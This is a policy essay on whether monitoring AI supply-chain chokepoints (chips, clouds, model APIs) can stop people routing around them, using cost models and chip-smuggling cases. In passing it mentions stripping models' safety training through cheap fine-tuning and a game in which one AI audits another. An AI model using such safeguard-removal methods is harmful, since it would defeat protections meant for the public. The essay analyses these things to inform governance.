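# Can Monitoring AI Chokepoints Control the Routes Around Them?

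## Chokepoints, monitoring and control in the AI supply chain

Advanced AI depends on specialised chips, called accelerators, that a handful of companies design, make and operate. Developers train the most capable models in data centres with tens of thousands of these chips. Most people use the finished models by sending requests over the internet to the companies that run them. A chokepoint is a stage of this supply chain run by so few firms or states that most users have to go through them.

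Governments can monitor a chokepoint or use it to control access. Monitoring means collecting information (sales records, customer identities, inspections, usage analysis) without turning anyone away. Control means refusing, licensing, capping or technically limiting access. People who expect trouble at one stage may try to avoid both by smuggling chips, renting them abroad, copying a model through its own interface, downloading a free one or buying from a rival supplier. How well monitoring works against them, and whether refusing them access works better, depends a good deal on what passes through each stage and who can see it.

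### One chip, from designer to user

Nvidia designs most AI accelerators but outsources their manufacture. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes the supply chain. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, may fabricate the main processor. SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside it. TSMC's CoWoS process joins the two in one package, and contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn) or Wistron build the package into servers. Earlier in the chain, the Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits.

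Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration at these stages with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share, multiplied by 10,000. TSMC's 90% share of advanced packaging alone contributes 0.9² × 10,000 = 8,100. US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is a little over one for packaging, about seven for cloud and about nine for model usage. The figures below are Akimitsu's, as of July 2026.

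| Stage | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest of three makers) | 4,174 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 |
| AI accelerators | 86% (one firm) | not available |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top provider) | about 1,150 |

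Some of these figures are less reliable than they appear. The model figure comes from a single platform, OpenRouter, which routes requests to many models but doesn't cover all AI use. Akimitsu also gives Taiwan 92% of leading-edge logic manufacturing, but that figure comes from a 2021 source. Nvidia's 86% share of accelerators is hard to reconcile with estimates of computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Google's own TPU chips supply almost 4 million H100-equivalents out of a world total of about 20 million. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. If Google's chips supply about a fifth of the total, Nvidia's cannot supply 86%. The 86% presumably covers chips sold on the open market, which would include few of Google's TPUs.

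Before chips leave the factory, they can be counted mostly by asking the few firms that make them. Proposals for an international AI treaty therefore start with chip production. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes tracking every chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a controlled facility. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes starting with monitoring of memory production, logic fabrication and the steps after them, along with key inputs such as EUV machines.

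The final owners of AI chips become harder to identify from the first sale. NVIDIA distinguishes its direct customers, including server makers, distributors and system integrators, from the indirect customers who buy through them, such as clouds, enterprises and public bodies. One direct customer accounted for 22% of its revenue in fiscal 2026, but that customer may not run AI models. TrendForce lists Foxconn, Quanta and Dell as examples of direct customers, and Fortune (2025) noted that direct customers may not be the chips' ultimate users. NVIDIA's sales records can therefore show a company that assembles servers, while the final owner is named in another company's records.

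Nvidia's finance chief said about half of the company's data-centre business comes from customers beyond the hyperscalers, the handful of giant cloud and internet companies (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from customers beyond hyperscalers*). Data-centre revenue that quarter was $89.0 billion, so roughly $44 billion came from a long and mixed list of other buyers.

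Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. For Nvidia chips, it bases its estimates on company disclosures, analysts' figures and capital spending. Outsiders also don't know how many chips are switched on. Epoch AI assumes a lag of one quarter between sale and use, which gives 16 million H100 equivalents operating out of 20 million sold. The difference of 4 million is probably more than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined.

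OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Cloud providers can therefore learn quite a lot about even the largest developers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that billing data and basic technical data on hardware use are probably enough for a provider to tell a large training run from inference (running a finished model) and to estimate how much computing it took. Without direct access to the customer's code and data, the provider cannot tell what data went into the training or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Each provider's records also cover only its own cloud, so a customer who splits a job among several providers shows each of them only a part.

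The last stage is the model API, the interface through which customers send requests to a model that stays on its provider's servers. Because the provider processes each request, it can in principle read what the customer wants, which nobody further up the chain can do. However, the provider is one of a dozen competitors, while TSMC is nearly unavoidable but doesn't know what its chips will be used for. Companies further down the chain can see more of how AI is used but hold less of their market, and this causes many of the difficulties with monitoring.

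### Seeing what passes and cutting it off

In political science, the standard account of why states care about such hubs is *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019). Farrell and Newman observe that global networks tend to collapse into a few heavily connected hubs, because businesses gain from using the hub everyone else uses. A state with authority over a hub can collect the information passing through it, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few observers can watch everybody. It can also limit or penalise others' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Here, "chokepoint" means the stage itself, not the act of cutting off access to it. In their terms, monitoring is a panopticon effect and control at the point is a chokepoint effect.

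They argue that a state needs both a hub on its territory and the laws and agencies to give that hub orders. It may have the institutions to monitor others through the hub but not to shut them out, or the reverse. Their two cases differ in this respect. In financial messaging, where most of the world's large banks use the Belgian cooperative SWIFT, the United States and its allies could read the traffic and expel members, so long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could make its companies hand over information even without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institution for shutting other countries out.

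AI chips resemble the SWIFT case more closely than AI models do. Washington has authority over Nvidia and the big American clouds, but ASML and TSMC answer to other governments, so controlling the tightest chokepoints requires allied cooperation. Models fit the theory less well because Farrell and Newman exclude goods that have many suppliers and need no shared network, and a model that anyone can download nearly fits that description. They also assume that going around a hub is extremely difficult. Other theorists hold that using a hub to exert control gives people a reason to leave it. If so, the hub would become easier to go around the more it was used this way.

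Between merely seeing and fully cutting off lie several steps, and policy proposals often run them together:

1. Record-keeping. A firm stores what it mostly has anyway, such as invoices, chip-hours and types of hardware. Heim and colleagues rate this highly feasible, since cloud providers already do it for billing.
2. Reporting. The firm passes some of those records to a government, routinely, above a threshold or on request. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 called for cloud providers to report foreign customers' training of highly capable models; the government revoked the order in January 2025.
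3. Verification. Somebody checks that the records are true: that the workload matches the declaration, say, or that an exported chip is where its owner says it is (location verification).
4. Licensing. A transaction needs permission first, usually with conditions.
5. Denial. The firm refuses the sale or closes the account. Cloud providers can do this to any customer and regularly do.
6. Remote disabling. Someone stops hardware that has already left the seller's hands.

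The first three are monitoring and the last three are control. Know-your-customer (KYC) duties require a firm to establish who a customer is and who owns it, before or while serving it. They combine record-keeping and verification. Lawfare classifies them under visibility, which seems right because a KYC duty excludes nobody until another rule specifies whom to exclude.

Remote disabling is by far the least developed step. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and describes one design that scatters thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. Each block holds a usage allowance that counts down as the chip works, and the chip needs a new licence to continue. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. The obstacle is time. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip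 mechanisms, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to spread. *The Closing Window* (2026) also finds that work on chip monitoring is at an early stage, and says it must move beyond prototypes and demonstrations and would have to withstand attacks by states.

Most real schemes combine steps. In February 2026 the US government licensed Nvidia to ship small amounts of its H200 chip to specific customers in China, on condition that the chips were first inspected in the United States. The licence is a form of control, naming the customers requires knowing who they are, and the inspection is verification. The arrangement also depends on the chips staying with the named customers afterwards.

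Ansari finds the gap in that last part. US export controls generally assume that someone can confirm the end user after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but the controls themselves provide no way to do either. Without that information, a licensing rule binds only the people who would have obeyed anyway. Monitoring and control are therefore harder to compare than they seem, because control nearly always includes some monitoring.

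Control also needs a line between chips that require a licence and chips that do not. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, draws this line. It measures a chip's power by total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of those operations. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 8,000, and so does one that performs 500 trillion 16-bit operations. Because TPP rates a single chip, it does not limit how many weaker chips a buyer can wire together. Ansari counts preventing that among the abilities the rules assume. H100e is suited to adding up the computing power of whole fleets. Epoch converts each chip to H100e by its top 8-bit speed, which ignores differences in how well chips handle particular work.

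### Two sorts of way around

Routes around a chokepoint are either diversions or substitutes. In a diversion, a chip or a model's output passes through the monitored stage and then goes somewhere the rules prohibit. Better records might help against diversion, because there was a transaction to record. A substitute route reaches the same capability without passing through that stage, so more records there would not reveal it.

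Smuggling is the clearest case of diversion. Someone buys chips legally, often several resales after Nvidia first sold them, and sends them to a prohibited buyer.

Foreign rental is usually diversion as well, although the chip stays where it is and only the computing crosses the border. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon Web Services. This came out only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents. By that account, the missing safeguard was a duty on cloud providers to verify who was using their machines and tell the government (a US rule on such remote access carries the date November 2026). If the university had instead rented Chinese-made chips from a Chinese cloud, that would have been substitution.

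Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, with or without the permission of the original model's owner. When done through a model API, it begins as diversion, because every question and answer passes through the provider's servers. It stops being diversion once the copy works, because the copy's owner no longer needs the API. The provider therefore has limited time to notice.

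Open-weight models are the clearest substitute for an API. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run or alter them. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter, according to Akimitsu's figures. Much of that traffic still goes through hosting companies that could keep records, so using an open-weight model avoids monitoring through the developer's API but may leave the host able to monitor use. Users can change hosts, or run the model at home if it is small enough.

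Rival chip suppliers are also substitutes, though again not pure ones. *An International Agreement* acknowledges that China has an emerging domestic supply chain that already produces notable AI chips. That chain is still constrained in several advanced segments, and US controls cover chipmaking equipment as well as chips. A Chinese accelerator can therefore replace Nvidia's chips and still depend on a chokepoint further up the supply chain, so which group a route belongs to depends on which point someone monitors.

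### How much computing the misuse needs

Arguments about monitoring go wrong when they confuse two kinds of misuser. One is a state or company that builds its own frontier models in defiance of the rules, and the other is a small group that wants an existing model's help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

The builder needs so much computing power that it is hard to hide at every stage of the supply chain. By Epoch's median estimates, the five leading developers it covers each used between 615,000 and 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. But a chip-tracking system that accounted for 99% of the world's accelerators could still miss a serious programme. One per cent of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 is 200,000, about twice what OpenAI had at the end of 2023, the year it released GPT-4. Half of Nvidia's sales go to buyers other than the hyperscalers, and the missing one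 per cent could easily be among them.

The small group does not need a training run. It can use an API account or run an open-weight model on a rented server. Chip registers and location checks do not identify such users, and cloud monitoring mostly excludes them by design. Heim and colleagues aim their scheme at customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, partly to protect everyone else's privacy, and place access to ready-made models outside its scope. The model API is therefore the only stage where a provider might recognise the group from its requests, but it is also the least concentrated stage in Akimitsu's table and the one with free substitutes.

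## What theory predicts when a watched point can be avoided

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for governing AI through its hardware. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold, and very few firms make them. Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide, and their output is easy to measure. Governments could therefore use chips to see who is developing advanced AI, to steer that development and to enforce prohibitions.

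Those are properties of the chips. Whether watching them prevents a given misuse also depends on how the misuser reacts. The claim that it does rests on four premises:

1. The misuse passes through the watched point.
2. Whoever watches the point recognises the misuse.
3. Someone has the power to act on what the watcher finds.
4. They act before the harm becomes irreversible.

Monitoring works only if all four conditions hold at once. If each held independently 80% of the time, monitoring would work 41% of the time.

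### Testing the premises

Diversion routes satisfy the first premise, at least at the start, but substitute routes do not. Hardware monitoring also misses misuse that needs little computing, as Sastry and colleagues concede. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Other researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single graphics chip. *The Closing Window* estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

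Misuse is hard to recognise even when it passes through the watched point. An invoice for a sale to a smuggler looks the same as one for a sale to an honest buyer until a later record shows otherwise. For rented chips, Ansari reports that software can identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but only in data centres whose users cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested it on users who disguise their work. No published study gives the rate of false alarms when inspectors infer training from power consumption. The compute rules that Ansari reviews in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' self-reported figures.

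*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a different difficulty with model APIs. A cloud provider that checks the identity of customers training large models deals with a few big clients running long jobs, while an API provider receives enormous numbers of small requests, many of them generated by programs.

Authorities can lack the power to act on a hub even when it is within their reach. Farrell and Newman point out that the EU had no unified regulator for this purpose and could control SWIFT only when member states agreed unanimously. With diversion, a seller that discovers a smuggled chip can refuse the next order, but it can't recover the chip from a country that won't cooperate. With substitutes, there may be no single point at which to act, as in Farrell and Newman's example of the oil market.

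Technical controls don't close this gap. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing models in use. Commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, but he judges none adequate against a state that runs the models itself. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) also removes safeguards built into the model, although controls at the hosting platform can survive it. These are expert ratings, and a second rater checked only seven of the 20, agreeing exactly on five.

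Late detection is more useful for chips than for models. If inspectors find a diverted chip after a year, they have failed to prevent a year of its use but may still stop the rest. They have no similar opportunity once a model has been copied. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and *The Closing Window* calls verified deletion of a model an unsolved problem.

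### A small cost model

This example uses invented numbers. An actor values some capability at V = 100. The watched route costs c0 = 10 plus an expected penalty of 40, which is the chance of detection (p = 0.2) times the penalty (F = 200), for a total of 50. The way around costs c1 = 40. The actor takes the cheaper route if it costs less than the capability is worth, so the scheme prevents misuse only if both c0 + pF and c1 exceed V. Here both are below V, so the actor takes the way around and gains 100 − 40 = 60.

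Raising the penalty has no effect here because the actor no longer uses the route where it applies. A total ban at the watched point works like an infinite penalty, and the actor still pays 40. Prevention requires a higher c1. Monitoring can raise c1 for diversion, because a diverter has to obtain goods from the watched seller or its customers, forge papers and pay intermediaries who take risks themselves. Suppose monitoring raises c1 to 110.

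| Policy | Watched route | Way around | What the actor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 10 | 40 | Uses the watched route, pays 10 |
| Monitoring at the point | 50 | 40 | Goes around, pays 40 |
| Total ban at the point | closed | 40 | Goes around, pays 40 |
| Monitoring at the point and of diversion | 50 | 110 | Uses the watched route, pays 50 |
| Total ban, with monitoring of diversion | closed | 110 | Gives up |

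Once the detour costs 110, the actor returns to the watched route and continues at a cost of 50. In this example, the ban and monitoring succeed only when combined, though monitoring could succeed without the ban if the chance of detection on the watched route rose above 0.45.

The same checks don't change the price of a substitute. An open-weight model that does the job for 40 still costs 40, however carefully Nvidia screens its customers. The substitute may be worse, but an actor who has lost every other route will still use it if it is worth more than it costs. For example, a model that is worth only 60 to the actor and costs 15 to run still yields 45. How much weaker the substitute is depends on how far open models lag.

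The policies that fail to stop this actor still raise the cost of the cheapest route from 10 to 40, which deters anyone who values the capability at between 10 and 40. Casual misusers may well fall in that range, but states and well-funded groups probably don't.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) makes the practical argument for raising c1. It accepts that every check can be evaded and that most of its proposals require some trust in the exporter or the chip's owner, who could supply false documents. But it argues that each check adds cost and friction, and that these compound when several checks operate together. This is plausible, but whether the total ever exceeds V is an empirical question.

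The model's simplifications mostly make enforcement look more effective than it would be. It assumes that the chance of detection and the size of the penalty are independent, but the theory of inspection games suggests they are linked. In such a game, one side chooses how often to check and the other how often to cheat. A heavier penalty lets the inspector check less often for the same deterrence. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds this "paradox of penalties" in a game between one AI model that solves tasks and another that audits it. In that game, the rate of good behaviour depends only on the auditor's payoffs. In the example above, an agency that doubled F to 400 might let p fall to 0.1, leaving the expected penalty at 40.

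Speed, however, helps the enforcer. If it can stop the misuse in time, an actor who is caught also loses the capability. This adds pV = 20 to the watched route, bringing it to 70, but leaves the detour at 40.

### Strictness against visibility

With F = 200, the watched route stays cheaper than the detour until the chance of detection, p, reaches 0.15. If a hundred identical actors face this choice, they all stay at p = 0.14, and the watcher catches about 14 of them. At p = 0.16 they all leave, and it catches none. Real actors differ and would leave gradually as p rises, but past some level, stricter enforcement at the point still drives away the people the watcher most wants to see.

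Farrell and Newman describe early signs of states preparing to leave hubs that others use against them. After Washington initially cut the Chinese firm ZTE off from its suppliers, Beijing reconsidered its reliance on foreign chip makers. Russia, threatened with exclusion from SWIFT, was reportedly interested in a blockchain-based payment system. European governments explored ways to finance trade outside the American system, though Farrell and Newman thought the immediate effect might be small.

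Sastry and colleagues predicted that in the short term, buyers would get around AI chip controls by smuggling chips, using chips that the rules don't cover, or renting computing power from a cloud provider. Over a longer period, the controls would strengthen China's incentive to build a supply chain with no American involvement, though they called building one incredibly challenging. If China succeeded, the United States would lose both its leverage and its visibility into the supply chain.

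The evidence since then is harder to interpret than either side suggests. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that it claimed could rival the best closed ones, despite American limits on its hardware. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects conflicting verdicts on the controls. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warned that Chinese firms would design American parts out of their products or design around the rules. A Brookings article argued that scarcity may have accelerated Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use computing more efficiently. But another study from the same think tank examined thirty firms and found that the controls did not harm innovation. The controls didn't prevent DeepSeek from building a strong model, but we can't tell from R1 whether the company would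 have done better or worse without them.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) agrees that a non-proliferation regime for chips would encourage smuggling, training methods that need less computing, and domestic supply chains, but argues that states would join anyway to keep their access to advanced chips. In the cost model, membership makes the permitted route more valuable, whereas a penalty only raises the cost of the forbidden one. This incentive works on countries that want chips and have no serious alternative, but less well on China.

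### Records without penalties

Opponents of light-touch monitoring make the opposite complaint, that monitoring without punishment only produces a list of violations. If nobody punishes what the records reveal, F is zero and the watched route costs 10 again.

That is right about deterrence, but governments can still use the information for intelligence, as the United States did with internet traffic in Farrell and Newman's account. Records can also support a prosecution years later, and an actor who can't be sure that F will stay at zero has some reason for caution.

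They may be even more useful to people who have given up on prevention. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They want society to reduce the damage that a given spread of capabilities would do. The growth of downloadable models since 2024 has strengthened their argument about feasibility.

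Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* similarly recommends making the most of "adaptation buffers". A podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, defines these as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and wide access to it. Judging how much of the buffer is left requires knowing how fast the capability is spreading. Monitoring can provide that information even when it stops nobody, but only for the routes it covers, so the estimate will tend to overstate the time left.

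### Cheaper training

A scheme that monitors large amounts of computing becomes less effective as developers learn to get the same performance from less computing. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two consequences of this improvement. The access effect lets more actors reach a given level of performance. The performance effect gives every actor, including the biggest spenders, better results from the same budget. In the paper's example, the largest investor reaches a capability first and has moved well beyond it by the time an actor with a moderate budget reaches it.

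How much later is uncertain. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the computing needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needs 10^26 operations, the general reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order, an equally capable model would need a thousandth of that after a little over six years at the slow rate, or about 20 months at the fast rate.

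Sastry and colleagues put the cost of 10^26 operations at at least $100 million. Their inputs ($5.60 an hour for an H100 running at 30% of its peak speed) give roughly $520 million for that many operations, and about $105 million for a run the size of GPT-4's, which used a fifth as many. A thousandth of $520 million is $520,000, which many organisations could pay.

Sastry and colleagues reply that relative capability matters too. So long as larger training runs produce better models, the most capable ones will come from a few developers whom a compute scheme can reach, and society can use those models to prepare defences before the capability becomes cheap. This answers the worry about a state racing for the lead, but it is a much weaker answer to the worry about somebody who wants help with a pathogen, because a capability that is dangerous when new doesn't become harmless when a better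 one appears.

Events since 2024 have mostly strengthened the objection. Models now gain ability by computing for longer when they answer, which adds nothing to the training total. Ansari's *Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists this as one of four ways to stay under a training threshold, along with fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding an existing model. Ansari suggests, without measuring it, that a capability that would take 10^26 training operations might take only 10^24 if the model computes for long enough when it answers. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations remains in force and places no duty on the answering stage.

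In 2024, Sastry and colleagues also considered massively decentralised training technically infeasible. *The Closing Window* cites work published in 2026, by frontier companies and smaller groups, on efficient training across separate sites. However, it notes that if a model needs a great deal of computing power to produce dangerous answers, only large clusters may be able to produce them, and a monitoring scheme would already watch those clusters.

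### Restricting open models

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open models may move risk without reducing it, unless users have a supervised alternative. Most countries can't train frontier models. By a count he cites, only 39 host public cloud regions, and 30 of those have the graphics chips AI needs. If countries that can't train frontier models lost access to open weights, he expects users there to turn to informal channels, foreign clouds and suppliers beyond Western rules.

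Gomes compares three regimes. Restriction alone moves demand out of sight. Restriction combined with subsidised, monitored cloud access keeps more of it visible, though determined evaders still leave. He prefers the third, in which anyone may have the weights and the chips have built-in safeguards. The chips would log large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved copies and check in periodically with an authority. He admits that existing chips without these features will run for years, and that overly demanding rules would push users towards hardware outside the scheme.

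His evidence for displacement is indirect. It includes chip smuggling, which concerns limits on hardware, and a Gartner survey on workplace rules, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Neither shows what users did before and after a restriction on open weights, so the paradox remains a hypothesis.

Gomes also argues that restriction misses the real weakness, because fine-tuning can remove the safeguards of closed models too. He cites an experiment that removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's own interface, with ten examples and for less than $0.20. But OpenAI could in principle inspect those ten examples, while nobody can monitor what a user does to a downloaded model at home.

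*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares release policies in a formal model of social welfare. The policies range from minimally restricted weights to controlled access, with a "defender-first" window in between, when defenders get the model before its general release. Under its baseline assumptions, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, which scores -1.067, narrowly ahead of open release with safeguards at -1.112. Controlled access scores -1.459 and minimally restricted weights -1.955.

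The ranking of release policies depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, safeguarded open release comes first in 43.6%, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. These percentages don't account for how likely each combination is. As expected, controlled access comes first more often when adversaries are slow to find substitutes, in 25.3% of cases where substitution is slowest and 12.9% where it is fastest. The severity of misuse matters more, raising the share for controlled access from 2.5% to 38.2%. So even in a model built around substitution, the existence of a substitute isn't enough by itself to justify openness.

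According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), in mid-2026 the US government required a licence before any foreigner could receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, then restored international access to the more widely used one on 1 July. That month a large group of American technology firms, including most US AI labs, signed an open letter on the drawbacks of restricting open models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists those drawbacks as lost access to cheap models, weaker competition and slower adoption. These economic costs are real, but they don't show whether restriction makes anyone less safe.

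A single government would have trouble maintaining control in any case. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open and closed models as advancing in quick succession, with DeepSeek's update to R1 nearly closing the gap soon after the leading closed models had pulled ahead.

### The cost of waiting

*The Closing Window* argues that governments that respond to this uncertainty by waiting for better evidence may lose the ability to restrain AI development. It lists 15 ways this could happen and rates how reversible each one is. Five are almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Six are difficult to reverse, including losing track of existing chips. Four are reversible, such as states refusing to accept inspection. Because no visible sign marks the point when waiting becomes unsafe, the paper recommends acting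 early by tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, and steering small buyers towards renting computing power instead of owning it.

The ratings are judgements without probabilities attached. The plan also aims to prevent dangerous models from being created, and it concedes that containing one afterwards may be prohibitively difficult. It offers little against a small group using an already public model.

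Critics object to the effort and conflict that control can require. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that nuclear non-proliferation took a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was enforceable, though only somewhat, because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Frontier training has a comparable bottleneck in advanced chips, but a finished model has none.

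Acting early to protect the option of monitoring chips could also destroy that option. Export controls may push China to build its own chip supply chain, where outsiders could not later insist on monitoring devices. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists this among the possible side effects that still need research. Buyers have less reason to switch suppliers if chips are sold with tracking than if sales are refused, but they still have some, especially a government that doesn't want Washington to know where its chips are.

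## Chip smuggling: the known cases and the estimates of the total

Smuggling is the diversion route with the longest public record. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most powerful AI chips to China, which it denies by default. Prosecutors and journalists have found enough smuggled shipments for researchers to estimate a total, but the estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how many shipments went undetected.

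### Stopping shipments

The best-proven case is Operation Gatekeeper, a federal investigation in Texas. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to court documents cited in Townhall's *Houston Firm Owner Pleads Guilty as U.S. Seizes $50M* (2025). KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes the US attorney, who called Hao Global a shell company with virtually no assets and the case the first conviction for diverting AI chips. Companies and people with ties to China funded the scheme with more than $50 million in transfers.

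Hsu appeared to be an ordinary domestic customer. He bought from a supplier in North Carolina and acknowledged in writing that the goods could not leave the country without a licence. The first shipment went through Singapore to Hong Kong in November 2024, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Three months later, Commerce Department agents stopped 32 chips in Atlanta. In May 2025 an undercover agent watched workers disguise chips in a New Jersey warehouse, and the next day agents seized equipment worth more than $30 million. Prosecutors charged two other men over that equipment and describe their schemes as separate from Hsu's.

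Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of Hsu's chips reached China and that they prevented roughly $100 million more from leaving. They therefore stopped about two-thirds of the value he tried to send. The rate across all smugglers must be lower, because this one covers only a smuggler they had already found.

### Inspecting what the buyer shows

Prosecutors in New York brought a much larger case in March 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* accuses three men of conspiring to divert an American manufacturer's servers to China. The release doesn't name the manufacturer, but The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that it is widely believed to be Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips.

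According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers as if for its own use, and the manufacturer's staff approved the orders on the basis of false records. The servers travelled from the United States to Taiwan and then to the company, which repackaged them and sent them to China. The company spent about $2.5 billion on servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

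The manufacturer audited this buyer in August 2025, and a Commerce Department officer inspected it in December. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators prepared replicas for both visits to stand in for servers that were already in China. The audit came three months after the $510 million in shipments, so it could not have stopped them even if it had exposed the scheme.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that BIS put a hold on shipments to this buyer long before the charges became public. Officials may therefore know of other cases that outside researchers can't yet count.

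Only part of this case is proven. Ting-Wei Sun, the alleged broker, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Super Micro's co-founder pleaded not guilty and that the third defendant had not appeared in court. Tom's Hardware, in *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, reports that the co-founder's trial was due to start on 2 November and names Alibaba as the recipient of the servers. Alibaba denies receiving them.

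Supermicro is not a defendant and says that its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme. In November, Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the company had cooperated only to a limited extent with the ministry's investigation, which Supermicro disputes. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reported that month that the American allegations had not been proven in court.

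UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿* reports on a Taiwanese case over the sale of 130 Supermicro servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. Staff from Supermicro and Nvidia visited the buyer's data centre in September 2025. Prosecutors allege that the visit failed because a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch knew the rented space could not run that many servers and hid this from the company's reviewers. One of the eight defendants, who worked for the data-centre company, denies any crime and compares his employer's role to a landlord's.

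A forged application for an export licence exposed the alleged scheme. Customs officers had demanded the licence, which is required for strategic goods, when the last 56 servers were about to leave for Japan. The requirement produced evidence that an inspection had missed, because it forces a smuggler to make a specific claim to an official who can check it.

Nvidia's visits also record only where chips are on the day of the visit. A broker told reporters that his order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia's staff. The order was for 2,400 chips worth $120 million, and Epoch AI counts all of them as smuggled.

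### Comparing deliveries with stock

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is the best-known suspect, mainly because Nvidia found fewer processors at its sites than it had reportedly imported. According to press reports that Epoch AI quotes, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia catalogued the servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000.

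A monitoring scheme should produce this kind of comparison between what a customer received and what it still has. But the comparison can't show where the other 50,000 processors went. They may have gone to China, or been in storage, in transit or at a site that nobody counted.

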